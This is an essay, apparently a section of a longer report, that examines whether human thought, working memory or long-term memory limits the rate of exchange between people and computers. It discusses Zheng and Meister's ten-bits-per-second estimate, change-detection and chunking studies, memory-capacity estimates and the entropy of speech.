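Zheng and Meister think that serial processing in the brain's central stages accounts for much of the gap between input and behaviour. Their main laboratory evidence is the psychological refractory period, a delay when people respond to two signals in quick succession.

In a standard experiment, a participant hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Then a letter appears, and she presses a key to identify it. The experimenter varies the gap between tone and letter. When the gap is long, she responds to the letter as fast as if it were her only task. As the gap shrinks, her response to the letter slows, often by a few tenths of a second, while her response to the tone changes much less.

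The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. Two tasks can overlap during perceiving and carrying out, but the brain makes only one choice at a time. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and carrying out 100, so either task alone takes 350. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, she has perceived it by 150 milliseconds, but she is busy choosing her answer to the tone until 250. Her choice about the letter is therefore delayed by 100 milliseconds, and her response to it takes 450 instead of 350. Lengthening the gap between tone and letter by 50 milliseconds cuts the delay by 50, and with a gap of 150 or more there is no delay.

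This explanation also predicts what happens if the letter is faint and takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive. With a long gap, her response will be 50 milliseconds slower. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, it should be no slower than before, because the extra perceiving happens while she would have been waiting anyway. If choosing the response to the letter took longer instead, her response would be slower at every gap. Psychologists can work out which stage has to wait by making different stages harder.

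The delay shrinks with practice, sometimes almost to nothing, and psychologists disagree about why. Some conclude that practised people can make both choices at once. Others reply that practice only makes each choice quicker. If practice cuts the time for a choice from 150 milliseconds to 50, the participant finishes choosing her response to the tone at 150 milliseconds, exactly when she has perceived the letter, so the delay disappears even though she still makes one choice at a time.

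Researchers also disagree about whether strategy causes the delay. Experimenters usually ask people to answer the tone first, so someone who could make both choices at once might hold back her response to the letter to avoid answering in the wrong order. The delay would then come from the instructions. To check this, experimenters can give both tasks equal priority. Some practised people then show hardly any delay, but this could also be because they make each choice so quickly that the two happen not to overlap. Zheng and Meister call central processing "strictly serial" without discussing these disputes. The evidence supports the more cautious claim that unpractised people usually choose one response at a time.

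They also cite the way people at a party follow only one speaker at a time. The ears process many sound frequencies at once, but the brain selects the speaker before dividing the sound into words.

A serial system can still be fast. A simple computer processor carries out one instruction at a time and gets through billions per second. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at ten bits per second each would narrow the gap, but by his own figures it would still be a factor of 100,000. A full explanation has to account for both why thought is serial and why it is slow.

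### An estimate for cognitive control

Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) tried to measure that pace more directly in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They define cognitive control as the processes that select and prioritise information for conscious thought and action. Thirty adults saw one, three or five arrows arranged around a point, each pointing left or right, and pressed a button to show which way most of them pointed. The arrows stayed on screen for between a quarter of a second and two seconds before a pattern covered them, so that people couldn't go on examining an afterimage. Each person did 864 trials over two sessions.

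With a single arrow, people were right at least 96% of the time at every exposure time. When three arrows pointed one way and two the other, they were right 56% of the time when they saw the arrows for a quarter of a second, barely better than guessing, and 75% of the time when they saw them for two seconds.

To convert accuracy into bits, Wu and colleagues assumed that a person shown five arrows looks at three chosen at random and answers if all three point the same way. If they don't, she tries another three. With a three-to-two split, only one group of three in ten points the same way, so she needs ten attempts on average and looks at 30 arrows in all. The difficulty of the task is then log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. If the display vanishes before she finds a matching group, she guesses. The experimenters then worked out which capacity best predicted each person's accuracy. The average capacity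 was 3.45 bits per second, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.12 to 3.70.

This figure and the typist's ten are both in bits per second, but they measure different things. Wu and colleagues define capacity as the logarithm of the number of arrows a person can scan per second, and 3.45 corresponds to about 11 arrows. Someone who scanned twice as fast would score 4.45, while a typist who typed twice as fast would double her bits per second. An arrow that may point either way carries one bit, so 11 arrows a second could be as much as 11 bits per second, less whatever people lose by looking at the same arrow again. The experiment therefore doesn't show that control runs at a third of the speed of typing.

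The estimate also depends on the strategy people are assumed to use. That strategy fitted the results better than two simpler ones, in which people inspect the arrows one by one, but it wrongly predicted that a four-to-one split would be harder than a two-to-one split. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single arrow pointing the other way stands out among four others. They expect other kinds of thinking to have a similar capacity, but they tested only judgements about arrows.

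### Candidate explanations

Zheng and Meister reject the idea that the brain needs billions of neurons to make up for each one being unreliable. A single optic nerve fibre can signal, to within a millisecond, when the feature it responds to appears, and a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as well as the whole monkey can. They also find little sign that the brain keeps many spare copies of the same neuron. In the primate retina, for example, each point in the visual field has just one neuron of each type, with very little overlap.

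They are also dissatisfied with "limited processing resources" as an explanation, because nobody has identified the resource and because making a decision doesn't seem to need much hardware. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings about how monkeys make simple visual decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 650,000 units, as many as there are neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly steers, finds food and courts with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains. These comparisons are only suggestive, because a unit in an artificial network isn't equivalent to a living neuron and AlexNet does only one job.

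Zheng and Meister are more sympathetic to an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it has no use for following several paths at once. If human thought reuses this machinery to move among ideas, it may have inherited the restriction to one path. Ten bits per second would also have been enough for our ancestors, because their surroundings changed slowly. This could explain why there was no selection pressure for faster or parallel thought. As they acknowledge, the evolutionary explanation doesn't identify how the brain's circuits impose the restriction.

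Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain needs its many neurons for switching between tasks. A driver looks at the road, the mirror and the speedometer within a few seconds, and needs different information from each. Making tea involves about 45 small subtasks. Rerouting information through the brain every few tenths of a second might require a great deal of circuitry, even though each subtask uses only a few bits. Zheng and Meister call related ideas about the prefrontal cortex very speculative, and they want experiments in which people or animals switch rapidly among tasks instead of repeating one simple choice. Even if switching explains the number of neurons, it is less clear that it would explain why people who do a single task for minutes on end, such as typists, also stay near ten bits per second.

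### An implant no faster than a telephone

Zheng and Meister apply their figure to Musk. They argue that the sense of thinking much faster than one can speak resembles the sense of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail. The scene feels sharp because a person can look at any part of it, although colour and detail fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Similarly, someone who could do any of about a thousand things (2¹⁰) in the next second may feel able to do them all at once, when she can only do them one after another. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion", and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through Neuralink's electrodes at about ten bits per second. They say he could do as well with a telephone, because engineers designed its data rate to suit speech, and people speak about as fast as they perceive and think.

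According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, telephone systems compress speech to between 4,750 and 23,850 bits per second. That is hundreds of times more than the roughly ten bits per second the speaker uses to say what she means, so a connection with more capacity wouldn't help her unless she had more to say.

The telephone is also a better comparison for an implant than the keyboard is. At one bit per character, an implant that let an average typist reach ten bits per second would more than double her speed, but she already conveys 12.5 bits per second when she speaks at 150 words per minute.

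Zheng and Meister extend the argument to medical devices. Electrodes that send raw images to the retina must supply enormous amounts of data, and Zheng and Meister report that every patient who received such an implant remained legally blind. They would rather have a computer describe the scene in words, because a person uses only a few bits per second of what she sees. A paralysed person who can speak could direct a robot with a few spoken commands. They accept that implants could greatly help people who struggle to speak, so they dispute Musk's strong claim but leave much of the modest one unchallenged.

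The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom Zheng and Meister thank for discussing an early draft, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get round this speed limit. The prediction would still hold if the limit were somewhat higher than ten bits per second. If people think at 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, a perfect implant would make their expert typist five times as fast, still far short of a speedup of several orders of magnitude. But the prediction could be wrong if people also do much faster thinking that never shows in their behaviour, because Zheng and Meister calculated every rate from something people eventually did.

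## The view that memory and attention are the limit

According to the third view, people usually fail at hard problems because they can't keep enough of the parts in mind at once to see how they fit together. For example, an analyst may approve a plan because she has forgotten two of its six conditions, and neither a wider channel nor quicker thought would help her. On this view, people also learn facts slowly, forget many of them, and often can't recall the rest when they need them.

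In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". By his reasoning, a computer reduces the load on an organisation only if it takes in more of what people used to read than it gives them to read. If an AI system sends the analyst forty pages where a colleague would have sent two, a faster connection only brings her the forty pages sooner. Simon didn't measure anything, but psychologists have better numbers for memory.

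### Items instead of bits

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compared two abilities that both seemed limited to about seven items. One was telling tones apart by pitch. Listeners heard one tone at a time and gave the number assigned to it. They rarely confused four tones but often made mistakes with five or more. Their answers conveyed no more than about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six tones apart, however many tones the experimenter used.

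The other was immediate memory, which is the number of items someone can repeat in order after hearing them once. Miller at first expected this to have a limit in bits as well. People can repeat about seven decimal digits at 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in all. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so people should manage only two or three such words. In fact they managed about five, and with binary digits they managed about nine:

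9 binary digits × 1 bit = 9 bits

5 words × 10 bits = 50 bits

The information rose more than fivefold while the number of items fell by less than half. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, almost regardless of how much each chunk contains. If he is right, we can't tell from a figure in bits per second whether someone is short of working memory, because two people who convey information at the same rate may be keeping very different numbers of items in mind.

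The forum post *One Minute Every Moment* estimates that the working memory of Andrea Muzii, a memory athlete, holds at least 2,016 bits, because Muzii memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. But five minutes is long enough to form long-term memories, which memory athletes train themselves to do. The feat is better evidence of how fast someone can learn (about 7 bits per second) than of how much working memory holds.

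Miller offered seven as a rough estimate of the limit. In *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015), Cowan finds it odd that few psychologists went on to study the number itself for about 40 years. His own review of many kinds of experiment, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), put the limit at three to five chunks. Miller's figure was higher partly because people were silently repeating items or grouping them. When experimenters prevent this, people remember only about four.

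One way to test whether people hold a fixed number of chunks is to teach them new chunks and count again. *Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task* did this by training people on pairs of words. After training, they recalled more words from a list but about the same number of chunks, counting each learned pair as one chunk.

### Measuring capacity with coloured squares

Luck and Vogel (1997), in *The capacity of visual working memory for features and conjunctions*, used a test that leaves little opportunity for grouping or silent repetition. Participants saw some coloured squares for a tenth of a second. The screen went blank for just under a second, then the squares came back, and participants had to say whether one of them had changed colour. They made almost no mistakes with up to three squares, and more and more mistakes from four upwards. Showing the squares for half a second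 didn't help, so participants weren't short of time to see them.

Psychologists call this a change-detection task, and they convert the answers into an estimate of how many items a person holds, known as K. *The voluntary utilization of visual working memory* uses a common version, in which four or eight squares appear for 200 milliseconds and, after a second's delay, a single square comes back in one of the positions. The participant says whether it has the same colour as before. The hit rate H is the share of changes she reports, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of unchanged squares that she wrongly reports as changed. Then

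K = N × (H − FA)

where N is the number of squares in the first display.

The formula assumes that she either remembers a square or knows nothing about it. If she holds K of the N squares, the chance that she holds the one being tested is K/N, and in that case she answers correctly. Otherwise she guesses, and says "changed" with some probability g. This gives

H = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g

FA = (1 − K/N) × g

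Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guesses and leaves K/N. Suppose there are eight squares, and she reports 70% of the changes but also reports a change for 20% of the unchanged squares. Then K = 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4. She knew the answer half the time, and when she didn't, she guessed "changed" 40% of the time.

A test that shows the whole display again needs a different formula. Remembering four unchanged squares doesn't tell her whether one of the other four has changed, so she has to guess on every trial without a change. FA then equals g, and the formula becomes K = N × (H − FA)/(1 − FA), which *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* uses for displays of this kind. With this formula, the same 70% and 20% would give a K of 5. K also can't exceed the number of squares on the screen, so a display of four would hide the difference between someone who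 can hold four and someone who can hold six.

Vogel and Machizawa (2004), in *Neural activity predicts individual differences in visual working memory capacity*, report that people typically hold three to four objects, but individuals range from about one and a half to about five. The limit also seems to depend on the task. Rensink, in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, points out that people seem to hold four items when looking for the presence of a change, but only one when looking for the absence of a change. He thinks these visual limits may differ from the limit on central short-term memory, so "about four" is a fair summary of many experiments but not a fixed limit on human memory.

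### Slots or a shared resource

Luck and Vogel also asked people to remember four features of each object, such as its colour and orientation. People did about as well as when they had to remember only one. This suggested that working memory has about four slots, each of which holds a whole object.

On the rival account, people spread a limited resource over everything they are trying to remember, so each extra item makes the memory of all the others less precise. Suppose someone who remembers one colour is typically 10 degrees off when picking it out on a colour wheel. If she divides the resource evenly, and the variance of her errors is inversely proportional to each item's share, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of items, to 20 degrees for four colours and 30 for nine. She would still notice red turning into blue, but might miss red turning into orange. K would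 then depend on both her memory and how different the experimenter's colours were.

The colour wheel helps to compare the two accounts because people who have forgotten a colour pick at random, while people who remember it imprecisely pick a colour nearby. In 2008, Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck reported that beyond about three items, the share of random answers rose while the precision of the rest stayed level, as the slot account predicts. In the same year, Paul Bays and Masud Husain reported that precision fell as soon as they added a second item and kept falling, with no abrupt change at four items. Defenders of slots can explain the early fall by supposing that spare slots store extra copies of an item.

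Fougnie, Asplund and Marois (2010), in *What are the units of storage in visual working memory?*, measured how many objects people remembered separately from how precisely they remembered them. When people had to remember both the colour and the orientation of each object rather than just one, they remembered about as many objects but much less precisely. In other change-detection experiments, extra features also reduced accuracy, although the number of objects still mattered. The simplest version of the slot account, in which extra features do not make memory worse, is therefore probably wrong. It is still unsettled whether there is also a fixed maximum number of objects.

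The two accounts predict different mistakes by the analyst who has to remember six conditions. If her memory has four slots, she forgets two conditions completely, whereas if it is a shared resource, she remembers that there is a spending cap but not whether it is 40,000 or 45,000 euros.

The analyst may also remember all the parts but connect them wrongly. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes on longer lists, but when they were wrong, they nearly always chose another word from the same list rather than one they hadn't seen. They still knew which words were on the list but had lost track of where each one belonged. In the same way, the analyst may remember that one month's figures are provisional but think the month is April when it is March.

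None of these accounts explains why the limit is so low. In *Dispelling the magic*, Taatgen objects that limited capacity itself needs explaining, much as Zheng and Meister object to talk of limited processing resources. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, psychologists once explained the limit by the size of short-term stores, but most now explain it by a limited supply of attention, which keeps a few items active. They still disagree about how to define and measure that supply. Cowan suggests that the focus of attention can hold only a limited number of items, while other temporary stores lose their contents with time. If this is right, people who say attention is the limit may largely agree with those who say it is working memory.

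### How many parts people can relate

The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tried to measure the limit on reasoning directly, rather than the limit on remembering things like coloured squares. They define the complexity of a relation by the number of variables a person must consider together. "Sales rise when we offer a discount" relates two variables. If the discount helps more in the north than in the south, there are three, and if that regional difference is larger in winter, there are four.

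People can often avoid considering many variables at once by solving a problem in steps or treating several variables as one, as a driver does when thinking of speed instead of distance and time. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others, because these are hard to split into steps. Participants who were used to reading such data had to work out from graphs how the factors combined. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than guessing with five-way interactions.

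The limit is again about four, but it may not be the same limit. People could see the data in the graphs, so they did not fail simply because they forgot the numbers. They struggled to relate the factors to one another, which fits Oberauer's proposal that working memory runs out of room for connections between items before it runs out of room for the items themselves. The experiment shows where people fail when they can't simplify a problem. It doesn't measure how often that happens, and most everyday problems are easier to split up than five-way interactions.

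People with more working memory also tend to reason better, but researchers disagree about how strong the connection is. In 2005, Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle pooled 86 samples and estimated a correlation of about 0.48 between working memory and general ability, after correcting for unreliable tests. The same year, Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed 14 sets of data and found a correlation of about 0.72 between working memory and reasoning. Their figure is higher partly because they compared what several memory tests had in common with what several reasoning tests had in common, which removes the quirks of individual tests. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in one ability that is associated with variation in the other, which is about 23% for the first estimate and 52% for the second.

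Even the higher figure doesn't show that a small memory causes poor reasoning. The most direct explanation for the correlation is that reasoning requires holding partial results in memory. In a matrix test, people look at a grid of shapes with one missing and work out which shape completes the pattern. Someone who has found the rule for the rows has to remember it while looking for the rule for the columns. *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* proposes an experimental test of this explanation.

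Another explanation is that people do better on both kinds of test if they can keep their attention on a goal and ignore distractions. *Regulating Memory Use* describes growing evidence that working-memory capacity is closely related to this ability. It also notes that in most laboratory tasks people are told to remember as much as they can, while in everyday activities they can usually decide how much to keep in mind. Someone making a sandwich, for example, can look at the recipe again. Differences between people in memory tests may therefore matter less in everyday work than in a laboratory.

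To test whether working memory is a binding constraint, we would want to know what happens when the same person has more of it and nothing else changes. We can't learn this from a correlation across people, because those with more working memory also differ in other ways.

### Whether slow thought and small memory are one limit

A defender of Zheng and Meister could reply that working memory is small because thought is serial and slow. Suppose an item in memory fades unless a person refreshes it by returning to it, and she can return to only one item at a time. The number of items she can keep is then the time an item lasts divided by the time it takes to refresh one. If items last 240 milliseconds without refreshing and each takes 60 milliseconds to refresh, she can keep four. If she could refresh them twice as fast, she could keep eight, so faster thought would also give her a larger memory.

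Some evidence for this comes from Patrick Cavanagh, who in 1972 compared how many items of different kinds people can repeat with how long they take to search for them in memory. Digits took about 33 milliseconds each to search, and people could repeat nearly eight of them. Nonsense syllables took about 73 milliseconds each, and people could repeat between three and four. Multiplying the search time by the number of items gives about a quarter of a second in both cases. But a shared cause, such as the syllables' complexity, could make them both slow to search and hard to store, without slow searching limiting storage. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, say the idea is more than 40 years old and has still not been conclusively tested.

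The two limits also behave differently in experiments. Hick found that reaction time grows with every extra bit in a choice, but Miller found that the amount of information in each item makes little difference to how many items people can repeat. People are delayed when they respond to a tone and a letter in quick succession, even though they have almost nothing to remember. In Luck and Vogel's task, people didn't remember more squares when they had longer to look at them.

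Giving people more time can help tell the limits apart. If someone fails only because she thinks slowly, she should succeed given enough time, provided that everything she needs stays in front of her. Wu and colleagues' volunteers did become more accurate when they could look at the arrows for longer. If she fails because she can't relate enough parts at once, extra time will help only if she can use it to split the problem into smaller ones. People's failures on Halford's five-way interactions seem to be of this kind.

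Writing things down should also affect the two limits differently. Notes should help someone who loses track of partial results, but do little for someone who remembers everything and just needs longer to work through it. Speeding up each step of thought should help the second person and do little for the first, unless the refreshing account is right and the extra speed also enlarges memory. On present evidence, it is reasonable to treat serial thought and working memory as separate limits that affect each other, since a person who can keep only a few items in mind has to do more steps one after another.

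### How much people remember over a lifetime

Even someone with a large working memory has to get most of what she uses from declarative memory. Declarative memory is limited in capacity, learning speed and retrieval, and people can forget what they have stored in it. People often compare brains with disks, so they think of capacity first.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much people remember from their performance on tests, rather than by counting parts of the brain. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the main method. Landauer analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. They were tested minutes or days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise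 their scores. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, to work out how many right answers came from memory and how many from good guesses. He then converted the difference into bits and divided it by the participants' study time.

Landauer arrived at two bits per second in this way, and the rate was much the same for every kind of material. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day over 70 years would take in about 3 billion bits, or some 370 megabytes. McDonnell and colleagues report that Landauer's allowance for forgetting reduces this to about 2 billion bits. He also made an estimate from vocabulary, using a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew and allowing 30 to 50 bits for each. His estimates came out around a billion bits, and Merkle thinks they are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

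| What the estimate counts | Bits | Approximate size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, at 5 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 50 terabytes | Zheng and Meister |
| A hundred years of learning at 10 bits per second, day and night | 3 × 10¹⁰ | Under 4 gigabytes | Zheng and Meister |
| The whole human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 0.8 gigabytes | Zheng and Meister |
| What people retain over a lifetime | 2 × 10⁹ | 240 megabytes | Landauer |

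Zheng and Meister include the genome because some of the brain's wiring is inherited. The genome and a century of learning together come to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of their figure for the synapses. They describe the learning rate they use as that of a card champion, but their own figure for the champion is higher, at 17.7 bits per second. Using that figure would give about 7 gigabytes of learning, which doesn't change the conclusion. Landauer's estimate of what people retain is smaller still, about 1/250,000 of the synapse figure.

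The figure for the synapses may not measure storage for lasting memories. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) lists reasons to doubt that synapses preserve memories for decades. In the hippocampus, a part of the brain people need to form new memories, most of the small outgrowths that carry synapses are replaced about every two weeks. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that cells may store memories through the activity of their genes, but calls part of this proposal speculation.

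Comparing sizes also can't prove that there is room to spare, because the brain may need a lot of hardware for each bit it keeps. Landauer suggested that people recall facts so flexibly because their capacity is much larger than what they store, and he wrote of "profligate use of capacity". If the brain used 250,000 bits of hardware for each remembered bit, what a person remembers would fill 50 terabytes.

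Better evidence comes from giving people a great deal to remember and checking whether they run out of room. Lionel Standing did this with pictures in 1973. In his largest experiment, people looked at 10,000 pictures over several days. He then showed them pairs consisting of an old picture and a new one, and they picked the old one 83% of the time. Since someone who remembers nothing is right half of the time, the share of pictures they remembered, p, is given by

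p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.83

so p is 0.66, or about 6,600 pictures. Across his experiments, the number that people remembered kept rising with the number they had seen, with no sign of a ceiling.

People may need to remember only the gist of a picture to tell it apart from a very different one. In 2008, Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and colleagues tested memory for detail by showing people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. People then picked the object they had seen over an entirely different one 92% of the time. They were still right 88% of the time when the alternative was another example of the same kind of object, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state, such as a cupboard with its door open instead of closed. People can evidently store thousands of fairly detailed memories in an afternoon.

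### Learning, forgetting and retrieving

These experiments make storage space an unlikely limit, but they don't show that learning is fast. An average reader takes in about 20 bits per second, and at Landauer's rate she would keep about a tenth of that. The fraction is rough because the two figures come from different methods, but it agrees with the common experience of finishing a chapter and remembering very little of it.

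Training helps people memorize faster, and the record holders in memory contests learned roughly two to nine times as fast as Landauer's participants. Zheng and Meister could find only one scientific report of much faster learning. It described a woman who looked at a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye for two minutes and, on another day, could combine it with a second pattern that she saw with the other eye. She would have had to memorize nearly 100 bits per second. No supporting reports have followed, and Zheng and Meister doubt the claim.

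People may soon forget what they take in. Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first well-known measurements of this in 1885, using himself as the only participant. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He measured how much he had retained by the share of the original learning time he saved the second time. He saved 58% after twenty minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. By this measure, he forgot more in the first hour than in the rest of the month.

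The shape of this curve is more general than its numbers. Thalheimer (2010), in *How Much Do People Forget?*, reviewed experiments on learning and found that people forgot between 0% and 94% of what they had learned. Even on tests three days to a week later, losses ranged from 2% to 89%. Much depends on the material and how well people learned it. When Harry Bahrick and colleagues tested people on the names and faces of their former classmates in 1975, recognition stayed at about 90% for 15 years. These people had practised over several years, whereas the analyst may read a client's brief once.

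Forgetting isn't always a fault. Some psychologists argue that memories become harder to reach roughly as the chance of needing them falls, which would keep useful ones easy to find. If so, a person who retained everything equally well might have more trouble finding the right fact.

A fact can also remain in memory without coming to mind. Alcorn and Thompson (2010), in *Inf1-CG Memory 3*, lecture notes for a course on cognition, explain that people find memories through cues, sometimes following a chain of associations, rather than by looking up an address as a computer does. In a classic 1966 experiment, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had people learn lists of words that belonged to categories. Those who received the category names during the test recalled considerably more words than those who did not. When the second group later received the names, they also recalled more, so the additional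 words had still been in memory.

This affects how much we can conclude from the picture experiments. Standing and Brady always showed people the picture to be recognised, which is about the best cue possible. Nobody who had seen 2,500 objects could have listed more than a small part of them without help. The analyst checking a plan usually has to remember what matters without such a cue. If a draft uses last year's accounting dates, nothing in it will remind her that the company has changed its accounting year, so she has to think of it herself.

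The limit on declarative memory is therefore more likely to be learning, retention or retrieval than storage capacity, and which of the three matters most depends on the task. Learning speed is a plausible limit for someone who has to use an unfamiliar subject on the day they start learning it. Retrieval is a more likely limit for someone with years of experience. When the analyst misses a fact, a colleague can mention it to find out whether retrieval was the problem. If she says "of course", she had learned and retained the fact but needed a reminder.

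## Whether faster thought lies behind the slow output

Musk supposes that the analyst has a complete instruction in mind well before she finishes typing it, while Zheng and Meister suppose that she forms it about as fast as she speaks. Zheng and Meister's estimate of ten bits per second isn't enough on its own to settle the dispute, which is about thoughts that people don't voice or act on. It is still the best estimate available, so it matters how much it depends on how they counted.

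### Thirteen or thirty-nine bits per second

Zheng and Meister give two rates for spoken language that differ by a factor of three. The lower one is for a lecture at a comfortable pace:

160 words/min × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ÷ 60 s/min ≈ 13 bits/s

The higher one, 39 bits per second, comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), who compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They multiplied the average information in a syllable by the number of syllables per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 bits, equivalent to a choice among 32 syllables, and 8 bits, equivalent to a choice among 256. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less, so the product stays about the same:

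5 bits/syllable × 7.8 syllables/s = 39 bits/s

8 bits/syllable × 4.9 syllables/s = 39 bits/s

Part of the difference between 13 and 39 bits per second is speaking pace. If an English word has about one and a half syllables, the lecturer speaks 4 syllables per second and conveys 3.3 bits with each. Speakers of a mid-range language, at 6.5 bits per syllable, would speak 6 syllables per second. Pace then accounts for a factor of 1.5, and information per syllable for a factor of two.

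That factor of two comes from how much each estimate allows for predictability. Coupé and colleagues took little context into account, mainly how well one syllable in a word predicts the next. Someone who hears "the analyst sent her client the sales" expects "report" or "figures", but a count that ignores earlier words gives the next word the same number of bits whatever came before it. The figure of one bit per character assumes a reader who uses all the preceding text.

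Estimates of that figure vary too. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists several, from Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character up to 1.77. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of a text. Their guesses implied 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 on the trials where people did best. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model and got 2.56 nats per token. A nat is 1.44 bits, and a token is a text fragment of three or four characters, so this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

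| Basis of the prediction | Bits per character | Speech at 160 words per minute, in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 26 equally likely letters | 4.7 | 63 |
| Matching strings in a million characters by one author | 1.77 | 24 |
| People's guesses, all trials | 1.4 | 19 |
| People's guesses, best trials | 1.22 | 16 |
| Shannon's range | 0.6–1.3 | 8–17 |
| A language model | 0.9–1.2 | 12–16 |

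A better predictor can only lower the estimate of the text's entropy. *LLMZip* (2023), which uses a language model to compress text, explains why. If the model gave probability p to what actually comes next, recording it takes log₂(1/p) bits. The average number of bits equals the entropy if the model's probabilities are right, and is otherwise higher. Suppose two continuations are equally likely. A model that gives each a probability of 50% needs 1 bit on average, while one that gives them 90% and 10% needs about 1.7.

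The estimate also depends on what the predictor has learned beforehand. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that a general compression program learns the language only as it goes through the text, whereas a language model has learned it in advance. That helps explain why string matching gives a high figure. Modern language models therefore support the lower estimate for speech, and better ones may reduce it further.

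The best predictor of text isn't obviously the right one for a question about human minds, because a typist has only her own expectations to go on, and a better model of English doesn't change how fast she thinks. If people need 1.22 to 1.4 bits per character, an expert who copies ten characters per second takes in 12 to 14 bits per second, slightly more than the 10 a language model might need.

So the figure of 39 is no evidence that people think faster than the figure of 13 suggests. An implant that conveyed the same sentences at the same pace would also score 39 by Coupé and colleagues' method. A gap between thought and speech would be evidence if both were measured in the same way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports Weisser's estimates of 52 bits per second for cognition, 35 for speech and 18 for text. On those figures thought is about 1.5 times as fast as speech,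 but such estimates are reliable only to within about a factor of ten, so there may be no gap.

### Movements and skills that the count leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and catch themselves when they trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024). In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", which Cook cites.

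He may well be right about the brain as a whole. But he also told the newspaper that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for exchange with AI systems. The analyst's brain may use hundreds of bits per second to keep her upright in her chair, but those bits carry no information about sales records.

Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics, has tried to put a number on the body. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he takes 14 major joints, allows each of them 10 positions, and samples them 10 times per second:

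14 joints × log₂ 10 bits × 10 samples/s ≈ 465 bits/s

This is the capacity if each joint could jump to any position every tenth of a second, but real joints move more gradually. If each joint were equally likely to stay put, move up one position or move down one, the total would be 222 bits per second. If each stayed put nine times out of ten, it would be about 80. The joints also move together, as they do in walking, which lowers the figure further. Some of the remaining information would not affect what the person was trying to do.

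If the body can carry hundreds of bits per second, that counts against the view that it holds back a faster mind. Angle invites readers to write a different sentence with each hand while speaking. The hands and mouth can make all the movements, so muscles probably aren't what stops most people from producing three meaningful streams of words at once. Angle himself says that if Zheng and Meister are right, the mind limits the body.

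Angle defends wide interfaces on other grounds. A camera needs a sharp picture to read a licence plate, even though the plate has only a few characters, and an implant may need detailed recordings to pick out a simple decision. He also argues that people who have lost their sight or movement want to see and move again, and that a spoken description of their children's faces would be a poor substitute. He has a commercial interest in implants with high data rates, but both arguments are sound, and neither depends on thought being fast.

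He also objects to how Zheng and Meister count bits. He imagines a fairground game where a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. As he reads them, they would count one bit per picture, for the choice of hoop, and leave out everything the player does to aim and throw.

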